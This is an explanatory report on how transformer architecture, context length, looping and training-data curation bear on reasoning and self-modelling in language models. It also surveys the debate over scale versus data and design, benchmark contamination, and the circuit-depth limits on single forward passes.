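# What architecture, context length and data curation can contribute to reasoning and self-modelling in language models

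## What do reasoning and self-modelling mean, and what can engineers change?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which fragment is likely to come next, appending it and repeating the process. Chatbots, coding assistants and the newer "reasoning models", which write pages of working before they answer, all work this way. In this report, reasoning means solving problems that take several steps, and self-modelling means giving a true account of what the model itself can do, will do or is currently computing. Researchers disagree about how far scale alone (more computation, parameters and data) will improve either ability, and following that disagreement requires a rough idea of how the models work.

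### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyses a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers and pass through 32 layers.

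Each layer does two jobs. Attention fetches information from earlier in the text. The layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the earlier positions and takes in their values, weighted by how well query and key match. In "Anna was late because she missed the bus", this is how the position of "she" can pick up something about Anna. Feed-forward computation comes next and works on the current position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole layer as a sum:

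vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It uses the final position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the entire text. The model then draws a token at random according to the probabilities or picks the most likely one. One complete run through this process is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

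Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same when a new token arrives. The model therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, and runs the computation only for the new token. In the plainest form of attention, a model of the size just mentioned stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 262,000, for every token of text, though many designs reduce this. A long context window therefore needs a lot of memory. The context window is the largest amount of text, including both prompt and output, that the model can attend to at once.

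An earlier forward pass can affect a later one only through the visible token it produced or the keys and values it stored in the cache, which are hidden from users. Anything a model reports about its earlier computation must therefore come through these two routes.

### Three phases of training

The parameters, meaning the numbers in the lookup table and in the layers' matrices, start out random, and training sets them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of general text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. Engineers track progress by the validation loss, the average error on text they held back from training. Mid-training continues in the same way on text selected for a purpose, typically with more mathematics, code and worked instructions. Engineers usually lengthen the context window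 at this stage too.

Post-training turns the resulting model, which continues text, into one that answers questions. It begins with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics, the scoring can be simple. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

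The training phases use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training and, for the 7-billion-parameter version, another 50 billion to extend the context window to about 65,000 tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion, so pretraining accounts for roughly 97% of the total. The proportions vary between models. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the same paper counts 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training and 8 trillion of pretraining. "Mid-training" also has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. This report counts context extension as part of it, as does the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language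 Models* by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025).

### What counts as reasoning

"Reasoning is not very well-defined," Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, before listing tasks. Most experimenters also rely on tasks, and in practice reasoning means the ability to do well on two kinds of test. Most of the tests are problems that take several steps and have an answer a grader can check, such as mathematics questions, logic puzzles and programming tasks. In the others, the model sees a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and must apply it to a new case. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best known of these.

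A toy task from Saunshi's group gives a minimal example of "several steps", in which no fact from the training text helps. Given a=1, b=2, c=6, the question "b=?" needs one lookup. But given a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, the question "d=?" needs two, because the model has to find that d equals b and then that b equals 2.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more strictly, as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what earlier steps found. On this definition, a correct final answer is weak evidence of reasoning, so the paper argues for grading the intermediate steps. Most controlled experiments on architecture and data grade only answers, so this report has to use the looser definition. But the concern is a good one, because a model can also get an answer right by reproducing a passage it has seen or completing a familiar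 pattern. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer, "appeal to ignorance", has to be remembered because it can't be derived. Familiarity can also replace reasoning on problems that can be worked out. A model may have to reason through a school-maths question if it has seen only three others, but may solve it by habit if it has seen ten thousand.

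This happens a lot with one popular model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues gave it only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. The model restored the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. Qwen could also complete 6 of the 30 truncated problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, but none from the 2025 exam, which took place after the model came out.

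The same group then ran reinforcement learning on Qwen with rewards decided by a coin flip, and its MATH-500 score rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought a reliable gain. An experimenter who tested only on MATH-500 could have credited the improvement to nearly any training trick.

Deleting copies of test items from the training data can leave reworded versions behind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. No single published filtering method removed more than 6.5% of these matches. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half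 of MuSR, a set of narrative puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it in any case. The model learned more than the answers to specific questions, but what it learned may carry over only to new questions of the same kind.

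The strongest systems have this problem too. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions from that benchmark, a set of 500 real bug fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the fix, including the line numbers.

Researchers have ways to tell recall from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two edits, one that slightly changes a problem's meaning and one that changes only its wording. A model that relies on memory tends to give the old answer after the first edit and, unlike a reasoner, may fail after the second. Neither edit would probably expose the narrow skill that Spiesberger and colleagues produced. The best check for that skill is a kind of problem that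 did not exist when training ended.

### What counts as self-modelling

Self-modelling comes in grades, and evidence gets harder to come by as one goes up.

The most modest grade of self-modelling is knowing what one can do. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly and compare its estimates with its record. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, object that such estimates often reflect knowledge of the world. A model can call a question about an obscure medieval treaty hard because it is hard for everybody, without representing anything about itself. A model's statement that language models are bad at multiplying long numbers is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because plenty of web pages say the same, many of them about systems long out of use. An estimate would count as self-knowledge if it tracked this particular model's successes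 and failures where they differ from what both general difficulty and web pages about AI would suggest.

Predicting one's own behaviour is a more demanding form of self-modelling. One task in *Me, Myself, and π* asks a model for, say, the third word of the answer it would give to a question. Another presents an ethical dilemma and asks which option the model would favour after thinking it through step by step. The model has to reply without any written reasoning, because otherwise it could produce the answer first and copy the prediction from it. Here too a model might rely on what people have written about how AI assistants behave, so Naphade and colleagues also asked other models, trained on much the same text, to predict the first model's answers. If a model predicts itself better than the others predict it, shared training text cannot fully explain its accuracy. They report that models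 did predict themselves better on average (p = 0.021).

Such an advantage does not prove that the model consulted anything inside itself. The answer and the prediction could agree simply because the same parameters produce both. For the dilemmas, the experimenters therefore used the model's quick answer, without any mention of its future self, as a baseline. They then tested whether the explicit prediction was closer to the model's considered verdict than the quick answer was.

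The most demanding grade is reporting an internal state, which might be an activation (one of the vectors computed during a forward pass) or a fact about the parameters. *Me, Myself, and π* formally distinguishes this from prediction. The answer to a question about behaviour depends only on the model's outputs, whereas the answer to a question about internal states also depends on the parameters. Two networks that always produced the same text would therefore share every correct answer about their behaviour, but their internal states could still differ. Naphade's group does not test this grade.

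Imitation is most tempting as an explanation when a model reports its own inner states. The training text contains many people and fictional robots describing their thoughts, so even a model with no access to its states would be expected to report them fluently. A report is evidence of such access only if it changes when the state changes. Experimenters can test this by setting the state themselves. In concept injection, for example, they add the vector of a known concept to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

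Researchers use "introspection" in different senses. Naphade and colleagues apply it to predictions of behaviour as well as reports of activations. This report uses it more narrowly to mean self-modelling that draws on the model's own internal states, and not only on what the model has read or could infer from outside.

### What a matched comparison shows

A new design may outscore an old one because it is better or because it used more computation. To find out which, researchers run a matched comparison, which holds computation, parameters, data or memory equal so that only the design can explain the difference in scores.

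A looped transformer runs its stack of layers more than once for each token. A model that runs 12 layers twice stores 12 layers but does the computation of 24. Saunshi and colleagues trained such a model on 250 billion tokens and compared it with two ordinary models. The table gives validation loss as perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Perplexity | Maths word problems correct |
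|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 26.7% |
| 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 34.3% |
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 29.3% |

The looped model does better than the ordinary 12-layer model on both measures. The two have the same number of parameters, but the looped model used twice the compute, so this comparison can't show that looping is worthwhile. The comparison with the ordinary 24-layer model, which used the same compute as the looped one, is far more interesting. The looped model has worse perplexity but does better on the maths problems. That advantage depends on which layers are repeated. A variant that repeats only the middle layers, with the same compute, scored 28.3% on the problems, slightly below the ordinary 24-layer model.

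In an ordinary transformer, parameters and computation rise together. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter in a forward pass and six in training. Repeating layers adds computation without adding parameters. In the paper's experiments, a model with 410 million parameters that ran its middle block four times reached the same validation loss as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Looping therefore made the model perform as if it were 40% larger, although the same amount of computation would have trained a better model without looping.

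Comparisons of looped and ordinary models should match KV cache size as well as computation and parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that each extra loop enlarges the cache if the parameter count stays fixed. Scarce training data can also change which model does better. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), which trains on little text, a looped model beats an ordinary 48-layer model that takes the same computation to run.

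The same caution applies beyond looping. A model that writes out its intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, runs another forward pass for every token it writes. A longer prompt requires the model to compute and store more keys and values. A model trained on "better" data may also have seen more data, or data more similar to the test.

Besides making everything bigger, engineers can make three kinds of change. They can alter the architecture, which determines how many layers a forward pass has, whether any of them repeat, and what attention can reach. They can lengthen the context window, so that each new token can draw on more text. Or they can curate the data, choosing what the model is trained on in each phase and so what its parameters come to store. Any of these might improve reasoning, or self-modelling, or neither. The scaling laws, as Saunshi and colleagues summarise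 them, suggest that a model's size affects general performance far more than the other choices in its architecture.

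## Is more scale enough?

If a model's size matters much more than the details of its design, the obvious plan is to keep the design and make everything bigger. Researchers have argued for years about how far that plan can go. Some expect nearly all progress to come from more computation. Others would keep the networks but train them differently. Others credit the training data with most of the progress so far, and a few think language models lack something they can't learn from any amount of text. Many of these people run companies that depend on the answer, so it helps to ask what result would prove each of them wrong.

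### The case for computation

The classic argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which doesn't mention language models. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount they have will stay fixed. With a fixed amount, the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. That helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a cruder program that uses far more computation performs better.

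Sutton's best-known example is chess. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton says that search and learning can make use of almost any amount of computation, but he leaves open which learning method uses it best, so design may still matter. He also ends by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models learn from human writing and so contain much of what people have discovered, so his essay can also serve as an argument against them. David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, is pursuing a similar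 idea. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to train systems through experience and play without any human data, according to an overview by the AI news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

The stronger claim, that a model's size matters and its shape doesn't, owes more to the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of Kaplan's co-authors, still holds a version of it. In a 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he has "the same hypothesis" as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The name is a little misleading, because the hypothesis is also about data. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary of the interview, lists seven things he thinks matter,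 starting with compute, then data, and then the data's quality and distribution. Evidence that well-chosen data beat a bigger training run would therefore not refute his hypothesis.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended scale in a debate with Yann LeCun that The Decoder reported. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule produced great complexity because it operated on a huge scale. He pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found that the networks contain pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He sees no sign of saturation. The comparison with evolution shows that a simple rule can be enough, but evolution took billions of years, and the comparison doesn't establish how much time or computation language models would need.

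A long plateau despite growing computation and data would be evidence against all of these views. So would a matched comparison in which a new design's lead over the old one widens as both grow, because cheaper computation would then never let the old design catch up. The transformer, whose history is described below, is arguably an example of this second result.

### Sutskever's new recipe

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling, first with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and then as a co-founder of OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he divides the recent history of AI into an age of research (2012 to 2020), an age of scaling (2020 to 2025) and now an age of research again, "just with big computers". He says that what companies are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out", and he expects another hundredfold increase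 in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

Sutskever's practical reason is that the supply of text for pretraining is finite. His deeper reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asks the listener to imagine two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are extreme versions of the first. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the public tests they want to do well on.

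Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, but not mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning. His one reservation is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

None of this requires abandoning neural networks. When Patel suggests that one of the missing pieces might be hard to learn, Sutskever replies that this shows a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he declines to say what the better method is. He has a commercial reason to keep quiet and a stake in being right, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion on the premise that it has a different technical approach.

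A larger model trained by today's methods would prove him wrong if it picked up an unfamiliar skill with about as much practice as a person needs. High test scores wouldn't, since he expects current systems to keep improving. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure that anything is missing. He puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" remain at roughly 50%, according to the publication Transformer.

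### The case for data

"Algorithmic progress" usually means whatever improvement remains after subtracting the growth in computation. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge calls the name misleading because he thinks most of that remainder comes from better data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, goes through Millidge's reasons. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend a lot of money on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

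Ho finds the point about text from other models the most persuasive. In an early example of distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's output, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. The 3% doesn't include training the teacher, which had to happen first. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability, which is different from producing a new one.

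Companies that sell data gain if AI developers believe this argument. Labelbox, which helps customers generate data, sponsored the Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Sutskever. The podcast later published the main experiment in support of the data view, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. But the experiment gives little support for buying data from these companies. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same free archive of web pages, and they did not test text that human experts are paid to write.

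Patel and Han think the benefit of good data might shrink as models grow, which would weaken the data view. A small model has limited capacity, so its trainers have to choose the text carefully, whereas a very large one can perhaps train on nearly everything and still extract what is useful. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages dozens of times, which they say works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

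### What LeCun and others think is missing

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, has been a prominent critic of scaling language models. He summed up his view as "AI sucks" in an April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He explains his reasons in more detail in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

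LeCun's argument starts from prediction. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. No one knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. Scientists handle unpredictable detail by ignoring it. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules. LeCun wants networks to learn such summaries. In his design, called JEPA, one part of the network turns the input into a vector and another predicts the vector of what comes next, so the network can leave out whatever it can't predict. The main difficulty is that the network can make correct predictions without learning anything useful, by producing the same vector for every input.

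He also wants a world model, by which he means a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model could plan by searching for a series of actions that leads to a goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. He says a pure language model doesn't search this way. Developers instead train it on the questions people commonly ask, and it produces nonsense when a question is sufficiently unusual.

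LeCun's claim about scaling alone depends heavily on the word "pure". He grants that some systems reason by search, where a language model proposes many candidate answers and another network picks the best, but he says these are "no longer pure LLMs". Since nearly every leading system now goes through heavy reinforcement learning, he could attribute almost any success to something other than a pure language model. His claim may well be true on this definition, but it then tells us less about the systems that companies build.

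In LeCun's best-known comparison, as The Decoder reports it, a large model trains on about 30 trillion words, while a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data, about 10^14 bytes, through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second. These figures are inconsistent, because at that rate 10^14 bytes would take about two months, and four years of waking life would come to more than 10^15. With either total, the child gets at least as much data as the model, so the comparison suggests that children have better data, not that they need less. Sutskever draws the opposite lesson, that people manage with "a tiny fraction" of the data. The disagreement depends on whether one counts raw visual signals, which are mostly redundant, and neither man settles how to count them.

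Direct evidence about world models inside ordinary transformers is mixed. *Transformer* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, but found the state of the board represented in its activations. In a later experiment, researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but the map they reconstructed from the models contained impossible streets. So next-token prediction can produce a world model, but accurate output doesn't guarantee one.

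Other critics emphasise logic and novelty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for over a decade that statistical prediction imitates the patterns of language without grasping causes or logic. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and concepts that a program can manipulate. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, compares a language model to a net that always has holes "no matter how dense you weave it". His start-up, Unreasonable Labs, combines neural networks with symbolic AI and presents a strong, light, flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing as an early success. Transformer's journalists then gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar result that looked passable to them. Papers on such structures go back decades, so neither system had to invent the idea. François Chollet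 designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this problem by testing whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before.

Different evidence would count against different critics. Success on truly unfamiliar puzzles counts against Chollet's doubts and, to a lesser degree, against those of Marcus and Cao. LeCun would need to see that a system trained mainly to predict tokens can plan well in unfamiliar physical situations. His example is a robot that clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher. He too has a stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

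### What the benchmarks settle

Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the view that language models would fail at unfamiliar or advanced problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard set-up (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

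Scores in mathematics have jumped similarly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and the set shrank from 50 to 43, but corrections can hardly explain such a large rise.

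A forecast that these systems would stay near zero on such tests was therefore wrong. The cause of their improvement is much harder to identify, because models released months apart differ in computation, pretraining data, reinforcement learning and perhaps architecture, and nobody has published a matched comparison that separates these causes. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. (A later section discusses whether this teaches models anything new, which is a question about training data.) In his Epoch AI article, Ho observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does.

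The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two different set-ups on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what stays in the context window. Scale can't explain the difference of 37 percentage points, because the model was the same in both tests.

Sutskever's suspicion that companies train for the tests also applies here. The foundation doesn't publish the scored puzzles, but developers have been able to study the format since March. The reworded-puzzle experiment in the previous section showed how a model can learn a type of problem without gaining a broader skill. The scores are not evidence for or against LeCun's main claim, since neither test involves the physical world.

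### Where past gains came from

Historical efficiency gains offer another way to weigh scale against design and data. Researchers ask how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. If it needs a tenth as much, they call that a tenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold and the contribution of the transformer architecture at sevenfold, or about 20% of the total. (Shares of this kind use logarithms, because gains multiply: two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each accounts for half.)

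The calculation gives the transformer a single number, which assumes that its benefit is the same for everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that dominated before 2017, at a range of small sizes and measured how quickly the loss fell as computation grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

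Some algebra shows why the gain grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls with computation C as follows:

- old design: loss = a × C^(−α)
- new design: loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal gives the computation the new design needs to match the old one, and dividing C by that amount gives the gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two designs improve at the same rate (α = β), C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design improves faster (β > α), the gain grows with computation. For example, if α is three-quarters of β, each 10,000-fold increase in computation multiplies the gain by ten.

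Gundlach's group found that most improvements since 2017 behave like the constant case. When they reversed four changes in a modern transformer, including those to its activation function and its method of encoding token positions, the older version improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

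Besides the transformer, they identify one other change that helps more as scale increases, which is a different division of computation between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computation to add parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow together. Following the earlier recommendation wasted little computation at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, but more at larger ones.

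Extrapolated to the typical computation of notable models in 2023, the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' account come out like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The transformer architecture accounts for most of the gain, but only because companies kept spending more on computation. Without that extra computation, it would have been just a useful improvement. The computation would also have produced much smaller gains with the earlier architecture. This counts against the view that design details matter little, although dozens of details other than the transformer made almost no difference.

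The extrapolation deserves caution because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while the 2023 estimate is for vastly larger models. Ho objected to an earlier version's extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach's group reports that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when it widens or narrows the difference in improvement rates by 25%. The group also concedes that someone might find settings that make LSTMs scale better, since few people have tried. Its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and since it ran no experiments on data, better data could account for some of the gap.

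Patel and Han measured the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a small collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At their largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

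This result is compatible with Gundlach's because the two studies have different starting points. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the architectural change that Gundlach's group found to matter most. Both studies find that gains from changes to architecture and training methods after 2017 have been modest. Patel and Han add that recipes may have mattered in a way their measure misses, because many of the changes let engineers train larger models without the run failing or the hardware running out of memory. A small experiment can't show the value of those changes.

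If the two gains Patel and Han report were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the yearly rate they give for both together, 1.57-fold, comes to only about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, the separate gains overstate what the changes achieve together. The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the Reddit collection, probably because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed that order.

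Estimates of the overall pace remain very uncertain. Those Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and 50-fold. He notes the strange implication that DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two don't look very different on paper. Even estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply costs halve every six to eight months, and points out that two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one.

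Measured progress can also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach's group consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which amounts to no progress. A company that extrapolated the first trend could therefore expect gains it would not get.

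Promising designs are therefore hard to recognise. Sutskever argues that new ideas don't need enormous computers, noting that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors of 2017 vintage. But he agreed with Patel that the design won people over because it kept working at larger scales. A small experiment can reveal a good idea but may make it look far less valuable than it is, as a small comparison of transformers and LSTMs would have done. It may also make an idea look too valuable, if a large model would have learned the same thing without it.

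## How much reasoning fits into one forward pass?

Making a transformer bigger usually means adding layers and widening each one. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so adding layers lets the model take more steps that build on earlier ones. Widening a layer lets it do more calculations at once, but none of them can use another's result within that layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps of reasoning a model can take before it has to write a token. A model that uses its layers poorly reaches that limit sooner.

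### Sixty-four swaps

A ball is under one of five cups in a row. A performer swaps two cups at a time, 64 times. The model receives the ball's starting position and the two positions swapped each time, and has to output the ball's final position.

The obvious method is to track the ball's position after each swap. Each position depends on the one before, so if one layer handles one swap, the model needs 64 layers for 64 swaps, but Llama 3.1-8B has 32.

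A quicker method combines the swaps first and looks up the ball's position at the end. Suppose the performer swaps positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. Together these swaps move a ball from position 1 to 3, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2. The model can work out this combined move without knowing where the ball is, and in the same round it can combine the third and fourth swaps, the fifth and sixth, and so on. One round turns 64 swaps into 32 combined moves. The next rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so six rounds are enough, plus a lookup for the ball. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, because the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps.

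The model can also write down the ball's position after every swap. Each step then only has to apply one swap to the last position written. A single forward pass can do that easily, but the whole task takes 64 short steps.

### The formal limits

Theorists study this limit by treating a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers is fixed. Circuits this shallow can count and compare, but they probably can't track five or more shuffled items through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. If they can't, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the cup game reliably at every length without writing anything down, however it is trained.

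The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in the input length n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. The class NC1 lets the depth grow with log n but limits each gate to two inputs. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists conjecture that it is larger, though nobody has proved it. Tracking five items is one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that a TC0 solution to it would yield TC0 solutions to all the others. It is therefore outside TC0 if the two classes differ. Tracking four items is easier because their rearrangements break down into parts in which order doesn't matter, and shallow circuits can handle those parts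 by counting.

These results assume that the model stores each number with a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text. That is just enough to represent a position in the text or an average over all of it. For a million tokens, log n is about 20. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text grows, the limit tightens to AC0, a class without majority gates. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

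But the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, and 64 swaps is not very many. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how many layers a transformer needs for inputs of a given length. They considered every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading from left to right. The cup game is one of these, with a state for each position of the ball. They proved that this many layers are enough:

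layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

(The brackets mean rounding up.) For 64 swaps this gives 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 layers, so 32 layers are enough. By the same formula, 80 layers are enough for 262,144 swaps. According to the paper's introduction, 32 layers can handle inputs of up to 107 tokens, but by the formula anything above 64 takes at least 33 layers. If the model has to reuse the same block of layers in each round, the construction takes 57 layers for 64 swaps, though it stores only 17 distinct layers.

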